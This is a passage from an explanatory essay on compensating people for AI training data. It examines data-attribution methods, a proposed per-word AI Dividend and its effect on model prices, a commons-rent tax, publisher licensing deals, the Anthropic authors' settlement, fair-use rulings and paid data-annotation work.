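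At best, 35 percent of those sentences mentioned both names. With models trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26 percent, and one method's lists consisted largely of sentences that mentioned only one name. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The person who typed that dateline could be paid when a model correctly names Argentina's capital. A small payment might be fair, because repeated mentions teach a model which cities are prominent, but the score doesn't show whether it reflects real help or an error. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to unfair compensation.

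The computing cost is modest for research. Yu and colleagues' main comparison took about 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), which would cost $7,200 at a rental price of $3 an hour. But Sindlinger and colleagues had to score samples of about 5 million sentences because scoring a full collection was too expensive, even for their small models. An agency could trace a sample of a chatbot's answers instead of all of them, much as music royalty societies have long sampled radio broadcasts, but it would still have to search an enormous collection for each answer.

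The choice of method would also cause disputes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Even honest experts could give a court different rankings if a publisher sued a company for a larger share and each side hired its own expert.

The agency would also need the training data, which commercial developers don't disclose. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call attribution "still largely unsolved" and ask what it should cover. Nobody needs credit for common knowledge, such as the fact that grass is green, but an investigative reporter has a good claim to credit for a scoop.

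### Why indispensable data can earn very little

Even a perfect tracing method would leave a problem of principle, because human writing has high total value for AI but low marginal value, the economists' term for the worth of one more unit. Water is similar. People can't live without it, so its total value is immense, but one more glass is worth almost nothing to someone with a running tap.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output grows with the amount of data raised to the power 0.06. Suppose a company works this way and earns $1 billion from the data of a million people, each of whom supplied the same amount. If they all withdrew their data, the company would earn nothing, but losing one person's data would cost it $60.

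| Way of dividing the $1 billion | Each person | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value | $60 | $60 million |
| Shapley value, counting only the people | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Shapley value, counting the company too | About $57 | About $57 million |

The third row counts the company as a participant, following a suggestion from Bax. The company and the data earn nothing without each other. When participants join in a random order, some of the people have usually joined before the company, and even a fraction of the data yields most of the output. The company therefore gets about 94 percent of the credit.

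The power of 0.06 is an assumption about firms in general, and nobody has established the right figure for language models. At 0.5, the people's combined share in the third row would be a third. Still, the example shows that providing indispensable data does not by itself entitle the public to most of AI companies' income. AI could not exist without computers and engineers either, and if every indispensable contributor were entitled to all the income, the claims would add up to more than the money available.

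In a small real example, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences behind the facts their Wikipedia model had learned, then retrained it. The new model still knew roughly 60 percent of those facts. Some sentences probably slipped through the filter, but models also infer facts from related text. For the facts the retrained model still knew, the deleted sentences had a leave-one-out value of about zero, even taken together.

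### Paying groups, or only for new data

Defenders of payment for data can accept all this and value the data of groups instead of individuals. Removing everything nurses have written from the training data, for example, might noticeably worsen a model's medical answers. Valuing groups also takes much less computation. Vincent and Hecht calculate that if everyone in California joined one of ten coalitions, an agency would need ten experiments for leave-one-out values and 1,024 for exact Shapley values. Even ten would be very expensive with a leading model, so the agency would probably use smaller models and hope the results also applied to the larger one.

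In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers, creative professionals and other small producers should be able to appoint representatives to negotiate with AI developers. The two sides could agree on a price without calculating exactly what the data is worth. Wührl and colleagues say that blanket licenses, which cover a whole body of work for one fee, may meet some financial aims without detailed attribution. Writers who want recognition would still need someone to trace their work.

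Valuing data by group would help the people whom individual valuation treats worst. As a group, call-center workers may have supplied data that a voice model can't work without. They would still have to organize, and their former employers usually hold the recordings. The group would also have to divide the money among its members. It could use the same disputed measurements or pay everyone equally, which any dividend agency could have done from the start.

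The other reply is to value data only in markets for new data. Marginal value is the right measure there because a developer is deciding whether to buy one more collection. The developer can train a small model with and without a sample of, for example, annotated X-rays, and offer up to what the improvement is worth. The seller knows the price in advance and can refuse. Nobody has to rank the whole population by what their data is worth, and people have a reason to produce data that models lack.

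However, such a market pays nothing for the writing that trained existing models, and most claims for a data dividend are based on that writing. Vincent and colleagues also note that this kind of market doesn't suit the records people leave while searching or shopping. A laid-off radiographer might earn good money annotating scans, as long as she could supply something the models had not yet learned.

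## A fee on each generated word and a tax on the use of public data

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (2023), Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, proposed an AI Dividend. Large companies would pay a fee for every word their AI generates, and all Americans would get an equal share of the money, including a radiographer with no new scans to sell. Three years later, Nick Vincent, who led the 2019 simulations of data dividends, proposed a tax on part of what companies earn from capable AI.

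Both plans charge for the data commons, the openly available material that AI models are trained on, such as Wikipedia, the public web and open-source code. Neither requires estimating what any one person's data is worth.

### How the AI Dividend would work

A covered company would owe a tenth of a cent for each word its model produced, with similar fees for images. It would pay monthly into a fund at the US Commerce Department, which would divide the money equally and send it out every quarter. Up to 1 percent could go to administration. The first payment would be a paper check to make sure the public noticed it.

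Companies would owe the fee on free answers as well as paid ones. A large company that sold its model to another firm would also owe the fee on the words the model generated when that firm used it. Someone who reprinted a chatbot's paragraph would not owe the fee.

In return, companies would get a compulsory license to train on public data. Under a compulsory license, the owner of a work can't refuse permission but receives a set fee. In American music, for example, once a song is out, any band can already record its own version if it pays the songwriter a rate that a government board sets. Under the AI Dividend, a writer whose work trained the model would instead get the same check as everyone else.

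The license's value to the companies is hard to judge. Raghavan and Schneier write that the license wouldn't supersede normal copyright law. They may mean that it would protect training and leave only the model's output open to lawsuits. But their policy page, *The AI Dividend* (2023), leaves the copyright cases then in progress to the courts, and some of those were about training. If the license took away authors' right to sue over training, many would want more than an equal share of the fund.

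The money would go to every resident in the op-ed but only to adults on the policy page, though both carry the same date. If the fund held $68 billion, it could pay $200 to each of 340 million residents or about $250 to each of some 270 million adults. A single mother with three children would get $800 under the op-ed's version and about $250 under the policy page's.

The op-ed and the policy page also differ on who pays. The op-ed limits the fee to Big Tech companies with substantial revenue, while the policy page sets the threshold at $10 million a year, counting all of a company's revenue and its parent's. Many supermarkets take in more than that. Foreign companies would have no threshold, because Raghavan and Schneier feared that American firms would use shell companies abroad to avoid the fee. For example, a student in Toronto whose recipe app had 50 American users would owe the fee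 from the first word the app generated.

A model is exempt from the fee only if all its training data is private and the people who created that data agreed to its use in AI when they made it. A company that licensed nearly all its data but also used Wikipedia would pay the full fee, so it would have little reason to license anything.

### The case for paying everyone the same

Raghavan and Schneier doubt that anyone can trace a model's words to the people whose writing they came from, but two of their reasons for rejecting payment by contribution would hold even if someone could. One is that it would be invasive, because an agency would have to know who wrote each forum post to pay for it. A woman who had used a false name to ask for advice about leaving her husband would have to tell the government she wrote the post or give up the money.

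The other problem is that payment by the word would reward "endless drivel," much of it written by AI. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, writes about 750,000 words for 50 cents. If a dividend paid a thousandth of a cent per word, those words would earn $7.50, or 15 times what they cost. A dividend that paid only for writing published before its announcement would avoid this problem, but would still be invasive.

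They also argue that AI needs a wide variety of data, so everyone's contribution is valuable, not just that of people who write well or often. This is less convincing. A baby born last week has contributed nothing, yet the residents' version would pay her. Alaska can pay babies because the public owned the oil, whereas the blog posts that trained ChatGPT belonged to the bloggers. Paying everyone equally is easier to defend as a simple way to return money that nobody can divide accurately. Equal payment would favor a laid-off call-center worker over a laid-off translator with twenty years of published work.

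### How many words it takes to pay $200

Raghavan and Schneier estimated that the fee would pay "a couple hundred dollars per person" each year. Paying $200 to each of 340 million residents would cost $68 billion a year, equal to the fee on 68 trillion generated words. That is 200,000 words a year for each resident, or about 550 a day.

AI companies probably generated fewer words than that in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that his company generated about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year worldwide. If half of those were for Americans, OpenAI would have owed about $18 billion a year, far more than its 2024 revenue of around $3.7 billion. That would have been enough to pay each US resident $54.

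Since then the number of words has grown enormously. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, reports that Google's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model. At that rate, Google processes 68 trillion words, or about 91 trillion tokens, in two days. But this figure is worldwide and includes the text customers send, on which no fee is due. O'Shei's view that much of the total comes from Google's own search and office products is doubtful, because Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) attributed the total a year earlier, 7 billion tokens a minute, to direct API use.

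If only 5 percent of Google's tokens were output for Americans, the fee would come to about $630 billion a year, or $1,850 per resident. That would exceed the total revenue at the time of Google's parent company, which reported its first $100 billion quarter in late 2025. Customers would drastically cut their use long before they paid that much.

### What the fee would do to prices

At three quarters of a word per token, the fee is $750 per million tokens. The table adds this fee to the prices developers pay for output, which come from OpenAI's and Google Cloud's price lists and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's prices are from September 2026.

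| Model | Price per million output tokens | Price with the fee | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $800 | 16-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $790 | 20-fold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $20 | $770 | 39-fold |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $760 | 76-fold |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $750.50 | 1,501-fold |

The fee would nearly eliminate the price difference between cheap and expensive models. Luna now costs a hundredth as much as Astra, but with the fee it would cost 94 percent as much. Customers would then have little reason to use a small model for a simple job.

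Raghavan and Schneier expected people to worry about the cost. They argue on the policy page that AI writes so much more cheaply than people do that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text with ChatGPT would probably be affordable for most uses. But their fee of $750 per million tokens was 375 times the $2 that OpenAI was charging developers in June 2023 for output from the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

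The reply works for text that a person would otherwise be paid to write. A translator might charge 10 cents a word, or $1,000 for a 10,000-word manual. A company that used AI instead would owe $10 in fees. So AI would stay affordable, but the fee would do almost nothing to protect the translator's job. She would get about $17 a month from the fund.

The per-word fee doesn't work for text that nobody would have hired a person to write. Someone who reads ten 300-word chatbot answers a day would generate $3 a day in fees, or about $1,100 a year. A free chatbot could not cover that with advertising. Even Facebook's revenue of $227 a year per American or Canadian user would pay for only about two such answers a day.

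The fee would raise the cost of running agents the most. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They write plans, code and notes to themselves, and often nobody reads most of it. Forkast quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who used $110 worth of Claude Fable 5 tokens in a day on a $100-a-month subscription. Output from that model cost $50 per million tokens. If only a fifth of the $110 was for output, Willison generated about 440,000 output tokens, and the fee for that day would have been $330.

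Larger jobs would cost far more. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, agents that each work on part of a task. If a thousand of them wrote 100,000 tokens each, the output would cost $4,000 at today's price and the fee would add $75,000.

Raghavan and Schneier's policy page applies the fee wherever output is first generated, which seems to include a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Google Cloud bills customers for reasoning at the same rate as the answer, and a single response can run to a million tokens. A legislature could instead charge only for words that reach a person, but then the fee for an agent that did a bookkeeper's entire job might cover only a one-page summary.

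Raghavan and Schneier also expected AI to keep getting cheaper despite the fee. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that both models cost at most half as much as their predecessors. But with a fixed fee, such price cuts would barely lower the total that customers pay. If OpenAI halved the price of Sol again, from $10 to $5, the total with the fee would fall from $760 to $755.

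Customers could still save money by using models that need fewer words. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, and a per-word fee would push every developer to shorten outputs. This might be good for readers, but it would shrink the dividend.

The fee would also leave very little for the developer. Suppose a firm has $10,000 a year to spend on Sol's output. At the current price, it can buy a billion tokens. With the fee, it could buy 13 million, and about $9,870 would go to the fund and $130 to OpenAI. OpenAI would have lower running costs because it would generate far less text, but the $130 would leave little for research.

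A lower fee of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of Sol and 2 percent to the price of Astra, but it would still triple the price of Luna. At that rate, Americans would have to generate 68 quadrillion output tokens a year to fund a $200 dividend, about four times what Google's API processes for the whole world. A tax set as a percentage of the price would raise the price of every model by the same proportion and wouldn't need constant revision. Raghavan and Schneier say on their policy page that the fees might be too high, but they provide only for increasing them.

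### The 2021 data dividends report

Vincent's tax grew out of a plan by the California Data Dividends Working Group, a group of scholars and practitioners that included Vincent. The group drew up the plan after Governor Newsom promised California a data dividend. It circulated a draft, *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020), and the Berggruen Institute published the final report in 2021.

The group reasoned that data becomes valuable when a company combines many people's records, so policy should deal with "our data" rather than "my data." California would tax companies on their data dependence, meaning how much they rely on collecting and storing people's data. The tax would use definitions from the state's privacy law and work much like its corporate income tax. Companies that sold personal data would also pay a tax on those sales.

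The report suggested counting a company's users as a rough measure of how much it depends on data. This works for Facebook, whose users supply the data it makes money from, but less well for AI developers. A company could train a model on the whole public web and sell it to a few hundred large businesses, and by this measure it would hardly depend on data.

The group preferred to spend the money on public goods, such as education, public wifi and savings accounts for everyone, rather than send people checks. It also wanted a Data Relations Board to study the data economy, advise the state and help people form cooperatives to bargain over their data. Companies that put useful non-personal data into a public trust might get a credit against the tax.

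The group's main argument against individual payments was that estimates of what each person's data is worth could create new inequalities. That is a good reason not to base payments on those estimates, but equal payments wouldn't need them. The group also argued that the public produces data collectively, but this doesn't rule out cash, since Alaskans own their oil collectively and still get a dividend. Education might help a laid-off worker find another job, but services such as public wifi don't give her money for rent. The Berggruen Institute planned to press California's legislature to act on the report, but the state never adopted the tax.

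### The presumptive commons-rent tax

In June 2026 Vincent proposed measuring a company's dependence on data by what its model can do instead of how many users it has. Every known way of building powerful AI needs a great deal of data, and Vincent argues that this still applies when developers use machine-written text and automatically marked exercises. Vincent therefore proposes that the law presume that a company making money from a very capable model owes a large part of that money to the commons. Companies with more capable models would have to explain more.

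The tax applies to economic rent, which is income above the minimum needed to get a product or investment made. If an AI company earns $30 billion and would have gone ahead for $20 billion, including a normal return for its investors, its rent is $10 billion. In theory, a government can tax rent without discouraging companies from building AI, because they would have built it for less.

The presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds until someone proves otherwise, like the legal presumption that a person missing for many years is dead. The company can lower its tax with "explained data," the share of the data behind a model's abilities that the company can account for and show it acquired fairly, for example by buying a license.

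Vincent's example is a company with $10 billion in annual rents. If the law presumes that 50 percent comes from the commons, the company pays tax on $5 billion. If the company can show that half of the data's contribution to its model's abilities came from licensed or similarly well-governed sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion.

To get the reduction, the company would go through five steps:

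1. List the sources of its training data.
2. Record how it got each one, such as by license, from a data union or from the public domain.
3. Provide evidence, such as contracts.
4. Show how much it used each source and at what stage of training.
5. Run experiments that change the mix of data to see which sources mattered for the abilities in question.

Independent auditors, many of whom might also test AI for safety, would check the evidence and decide how much of the data counts as explained. Tax authorities would set the rules, a public technical board would maintain the standards, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes. The first version could sort companies' evidence into a few grades, since nobody has an exact way to score it.

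The fifth step applies data valuation to ten or twenty sources instead of millions of people, but the result would still depend on which test the auditors used. A company that had licensed medical textbooks, for example, would want them to use a medical exam.

Vincent does not suggest a tax rate. At 20 percent, the company in the example would owe $1 billion before it explained any data and $500 million afterward. Divided among 340 million residents, that is about $3 or $1.50 each. To pay each resident $200 a year, the government would have to take the entire commons share of rents totaling $136 billion, or $272 billion if companies explained half their data.

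### Why half?

Vincent offers the 50 percent figure as a placeholder and doesn't claim to have calculated it. He thinks policymakers need to pick some number, and he chose this one because it also appears in the Sanders plan. There it is the share of the companies that the public would own, not an estimate of how much data contributes.

However, the Shapley value is the basis for an argument for half that Vincent doesn't make. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. If the public and the company are the two participants, and neither can earn anything without the other, then whichever joins second adds the whole $10 billion, so each gets $5 billion.

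If people join one at a time, however, their combined share falls to about 6 percent under Jones and Tonetti's assumption about data. They would get half only if doubling the data doubled the output, but language models improve far more slowly than that with more data. So a 50 percent share makes sense if the public owns the commons as a single body, but not if the commons is a collection of separate contributions.

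The tax applies only to rent, the money left after AI companies have paid for their chips and engineers but not for the commons. Vincent would therefore have a good reply if chip makers argued that they should count as a third participant because the models couldn't exist without them either. Counting them would reduce the public's share to a third.

There may be no rent to tax. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in both 2024 and 2025, and a company with losses can argue that it has earned nothing beyond its costs. That argument would be weaker if its losses came only from heavy spending on its next model, but tax officials would have to decide how much of that spending the company could deduct. Workers could lose their jobs to AI years before the companies responsible reported any rent. The per-word fee has the opposite weakness, since a company would owe it even while making a loss.

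### Synthetic data and ways to avoid paying

In 2023 Raghavan and Schneier argued that synthetic (machine-generated) data could not replace the public's data because it would cost a fortune to create from scratch and would almost certainly produce worse AI. Developers now use a lot of synthetic data, but most of it comes from models trained on human writing.

The AI Dividend appears to cover a model trained only on another model's output, because the policy page extends the fee to later uses of generated text that are themselves generative AI. Otherwise, a company could have one model write a trillion words, train a second model on nothing else, and argue that all of the second model's training data was private and used with the company's own permission. Vincent would give synthetic data the same status as whatever produced it, so if a company could explain 40 percent of the first model's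 data, 40 percent of the text that model wrote would count as explained. Under the presumption, if a company bought the text from a foreign developer that kept its sources secret, all of it would count as unexplained.

Automatically marked exercises are harder to deal with. Suppose two companies train on the same public text, and one then gives its model ten times as much practice on automatically marked mathematics problems. Its model becomes more capable, so the law wrongly presumes that it drew more on the commons. The company could try to disprove this with experiments, but it would have to show how much the model learned from people's writing and how much from practice. Vincent accepts that capability may eventually stop being a good guide to how much a model depends on data.

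Companies would also have a strong motive to exaggerate how much data they had licensed. In the 20 percent example, each additional percent of explained data saves the company $10 million a year. A company could set up a subsidiary that collects web material and "licenses" it to the parent company. Vincent wants officials to examine deals between related companies as closely as they now examine the prices that multinationals charge their subsidiaries. He also warns that the system would fail if AI companies gained control of the auditors.

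Developers might also try to avoid the fee or tax by giving a model away. Vincent would not automatically exempt an openly released model if another company later made money from it. Under the AI Dividend, the original developer would owe a fee on each word, even though the developer couldn't count the words a free model generated on other people's computers.

Some economists worry that taxes on computing power or automation would slow growth, and a tax based on capability might slow it more. Vincent responds that the tax applies only to unexplained capability, so a company could avoid it entirely by using data it had acquired fairly. This is good for innovation but shrinks the dividend. If the company in the example spends $300 million on licenses that let it explain half its data, it saves $500 million in tax and comes out $200 million ahead. The public fund loses $500 million, and the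 $300 million goes to whoever owned the data, perhaps a large publisher.

Vincent would be content with that, because he wants companies either to pay into a fund or to buy data in a market where its creators can bargain. A laid-off journalist might gain from such a market if the contract gave writers a share, but a laid-off warehouse worker with nothing to license would get a smaller check.

### Global data and national dividends

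People all over the world wrote the text that trained these models, but the AI Dividend and a national commons fund would each pay people in only one country. Raghavan and Schneier respond that the fee would apply only to AI used in the United States, and other countries could charge their own. They compare this to value-added tax, which American companies collect on services sold in Europe but not at home. On their policy page, they add that American data is the most valuable for models used in America.

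This last claim is plausible for a question about Ohio's divorce law, but much less plausible for one about algebra, soil chemistry or code. Even for ordinary English, a model can learn a lot from British and Indian writers.

A fee that works like a value-added tax may be a sensible way to divide tax revenue among countries, but it doesn't pay people for their data. A value-added tax raises the most where people spend the most, regardless of who helped to make the goods. Similarly, if every country copied the plan, each country's dividend would depend on how many words its people had AI generate. If Kenyans had AI generate a hundredth as many words per person as Americans, each Kenyan would get $2 a year and each American $200, no matter how much either had written.

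Vincent finds a single global fund morally attractive, since the commons crosses borders, but he thinks governments are more likely to set up national or regional funds. They would agree by treaty to send part of the money to global public goods and to institutions that maintain the commons. He hopes cooperation on AI safety might make such agreements easier, because the same auditors could do both jobs.

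A global fund of $68 billion, divided among 8.2 billion people, would pay only about $8 each. If the United States instead kept 90 percent and sent 10 percent abroad, its residents would each get $180 instead of $200, and $6.8 billion a year would go to projects such as Wikipedia and open-source software. This compromise would do more to repay foreign writers than a purely national dividend, at little cost to American workers.

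National dividends would still miss many people who lose their jobs. If an American bank replaced its call center in Manila with AI, the words would be generated for customers in the United States. The fee would go into the American fund, which would pay a share to each of the bank's customers but nothing to the former call center workers. The Philippines couldn't charge a fee of its own to compensate them, because the AI wouldn't be used there.

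## What AI companies pay for data today, and a proposed European levy

AI companies already pay for some data, mostly because they can't copy it from the public web or because its owners might sue. They buy licenses from publishers and websites, and they pay people to produce new training data. Anthropic is also paying authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

### Licensing deals with publishers and platforms

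In a licensing deal, an AI company pays for permission to use a publisher's or website's material. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists more than 40 such deals, but only about one in five has a reported price, and the companies have not confirmed most of the terms. These are the main deals with a reported price.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million |
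| News Corp | OpenAI | About $50 million |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 to $25 million |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5 to $10 million |
| Publisher of The Times of India | OpenAI | About $5 million |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million |

At the top of each range, these eight deals add up to $216 million a year, or about 64 cents for each US resident. The real total is certainly higher. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public deals and quotes a former Meta dealmaker who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Quartz (2026) cites a forecast of $4.44 billion for the global AI training data market in 2026. Dividing all of that among US residents would give each person $13 a year.

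AI companies pay whoever controls the material, who is often not the person who wrote it. Reddit's users get no share of the fee Google pays for their posts. More than 100 million people use the site each day, so an equal split would give each of them less than 60 cents a year. Staff reporters in the United States usually have no claim either, because their employer owns the copyright. The French newspaper Le Monde, however, has agreed to give its journalists 25 percent of what it earns from AI deals.

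Buyers increasingly want live access, which lets a chatbot look up and cite current articles while it answers a question. Media and the Machine counted two such deals in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Some deals also cover training, including the one between The New York Times and Amazon, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). The shift makes sense because a developer that already has a newspaper's archive has little reason to buy it again but can't get tomorrow's news anywhere else. The shift helps a newspaper that publishes every day much more than it helps a retired columnist.

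Several publishers sell to one AI company while suing another. Robert Thomson, the head of News Corp, told CNBC in November 2026 that his company would try to get AI companies to pay, and otherwise "we'll sue you." The prices in these deals therefore partly reflect what both sides expect courts to decide.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic, which had downloaded books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on lawfully acquired books without permission was fair use, and so legal. He also ruled that the piracy was not fair use and scheduled a trial over it, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

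American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work. Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion for the 482,460 eligible books. It settled for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the deal in July 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 percent. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. Each claimed book should bring $3,127 after fees and other costs, according to a calculation that the writer Courtney Milan posted and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces. The administrator scheduled a first installment of $2,203.56 for the week of November 23. The rest should follow once Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, due within 30 days of its stock market listing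 in November.

To qualify, a book had to meet all of these conditions:

- Anthropic downloaded it from one of the two pirate libraries.
- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the numbers that booksellers and Amazon use to identify books.
- Someone registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration also came within three months of publication or before Anthropic downloaded the book.

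Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including duplicates, so nobody was paid for most of the files. The registration rule excluded many writers who owned their copyright but had never registered it, which the law doesn't require. In some cases, a publisher had promised to register a book but didn't. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost as a result.

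The $3,127 is a poor guide to what a book is worth as training data. Anthropic says that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it has sold, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), although news reports, including one in Fortune (2026), say that it trained its chatbot Claude on the pirated copies. The company also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup ruled that this was legal. Under his ruling, Anthropic could have bought a used copy of each book for a few dollars and trained on it without owing the author anything.

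The offer that HarperCollins made to some of its authors in 2024 is a better guide. An AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on a nonfiction book for three years, and the author would get half.

### How much of the money reaches authors

If a publisher still holds the rights, the settlement splits the payment equally between author and publisher by default, which leaves the author with about $1,564 per book. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back receive the full amount. Textbooks have no default split, so the division depends on the contract. If the payment for every claimed book were split evenly, authors and publishers would each receive about $689 million in total.

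But there are far fewer publishers than authors. Bloomsbury has 14,087 books in the settlement, and Writer Beware estimates its share at $21 million. Many writers resent this, because they did the writing and their publishers have already earned money from the sales. Publishers can reply that the split follows a common contract term for money from copyright lawsuits, and that the author's half is much more than the usual book royalty. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that some publishers claimed the whole payment by mistake, and that the administrator has had to correct their claims.

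Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, raised the same problem for Europe in an October 2026 paper, which Rijo (2026) describes in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. In March the European Parliament had called AI companies' unlicensed use of copyrighted work a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko agrees that creators should share in the value of AI, but points out that publishers, record labels and film studios often own the copyright, so a policy justified by creators' human rights could leave them "with little or nothing."

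Izyumenko's argument depends on the difference between an author and an owner. International human rights law protects the interests of a work's author. A studio that buys all the rights to an illustrator's drawings may own the copyright, but the illustrator is still the author. If the studio licenses the drawings to an AI company, the illustrator gets a share only if her contract provides for one.

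Izyumenko considers two alternatives, an AI tax to support culture and a legal right to payment for each creator, and finds weaknesses in both. A cultural fund financed by the tax might spend its money on new films and pay nothing to the illustrator whose old drawings trained the model. The right to payment might be worth very little to each creator once millions of people share the money.

### Whether training is fair use

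US law has not settled whether AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, most of which depend on fair use. Kupferschmid writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

Fair use lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances, such as quoting a novel in a review. Judges weigh four factors. The two that matter most in the AI cases are whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the market for the original.

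Alsup gave most weight to purpose. He compared training an AI model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing writers without infringing anyone's copyright. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had offered little evidence of harm to their sales. But Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a model can flood the market with competing books as no class of children could. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

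Neither ruling binds other judges. Alsup's ruling on training doesn't cover most of the authors in the Anthropic settlement, because he certified the class only for the piracy claims. The authors in the settlement gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying, but they can still sue over text that Claude produces or anything Anthropic has done since August 25, 2025. The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which may become the leading case, had not gone to trial as of November 2026.

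Congress could decide whether AI developers must license the work they train on, rather than leave the question to the courts. Eastwood's *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training* describes three researchers' proposal for a "learnright," a new legal right to license work for AI training and share in the revenue. If Congress does nothing and courts decide that training is fair use, developers will mostly pay for material they can't otherwise access. If courts decide it isn't, developers will have to pay much more, but only to copyright owners. A call-center worker whose employer recorded her calls would probably get nothing in either case.

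### Paid work on new training data

Some people earn wages for producing data, much as Lanier and Weyl hoped. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers to help AI developers improve their models. A doctor might write a difficult case and list the points a good diagnosis should cover. The model attempts the case many times, another program scores each attempt against the list, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

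Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. That works out to about $50 a day for each contractor, or $1,500 a month, for roughly four hours of work a week. This is more than Yang's Freedom Dividend would pay, but it's an average, and earnings probably differ widely between people who work full time on a project and people who are waiting for one.

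Pay also depends heavily on what a person knows. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for its AI. On a less specialized Mercor project for Meta, about 5,000 people reportedly earned $21 an hour. Mercor ended that project in November 2025 and invited the workers to join a similar one at $16 an hour.

Projects often end with little warning, because the client has enough data or wants a different kind. In September 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, laid off about 500 people who taught its chatbot general skills, roughly a third of the team, while planning to hire many more specialists. Most people who do this work through firms like Mercor are independent contractors, and in the United States they generally can't claim unemployment insurance when a project ends.

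Robotics companies need footage of physical tasks, such as gripping a wrench or folding a shirt, filmed from the worker's point of view. There is much less of it than the online text that language models could learn from. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data. It's Time for a National Response*, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) describe how companies collect this footage. Garment, construction and waste workers in India wear cameras while they work, as do barbers and plumbers in the United States. The food delivery company DoorDash pays its couriers to submit videos of themselves doing tasks. McCullough and colleagues report that pay often falls as more people join, even when it starts out good.

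Sometimes the payment for data goes to someone other than the worker. A few startups offer households free services, such as cleaning, in return for permission to film the work. The valuable part of the video is the cleaner's skill, but the customer gets the free service, and the cleaner gets whatever the startup pays for the job.

Other companies buy recordings of everyday life. Neon, a phone app that became popular in September 2025, paid people to let it record their calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. It offered 30 cents a minute when both callers used the app, up to $30 a day. Someone who reached the limit every day would have earned about $900 a month. The app went offline within days of becoming popular, after TechCrunch journalists found a flaw that let users access other people's phone numbers and recordings.

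There are no official figures on how many people took this work after losing a job to AI. A laid-off lawyer could do it, with the knowledge that Mercor wants and the time to use it. But Mercor looks for expertise and has no reason to prefer someone who is out of work, so the lawyer competes with employed lawyers who want extra money. A laid-off data entry clerk may have no knowledge that the models lack.

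### Being paid to automate one's own job

One objection to this work is that it pays people to help replace themselves. McCullough and colleagues write that workers now produce data that feeds "their own disempowerment and potential displacement." The former bankers who trained OpenAI's models were teaching them to do the work of junior bankers. If the training succeeds, banks will need fewer junior bankers.

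A banker who refuses the offer doesn't save her job, though, because OpenAI can hire another who knows roughly the same things. If she accepts, she earns $150 an hour and her risk of losing her job barely changes. So it's reasonable for each banker to accept, even if bankers as a group would be better off refusing. The same problem keeps the price of personal data low, but here the group can lose its wages as well as its privacy.

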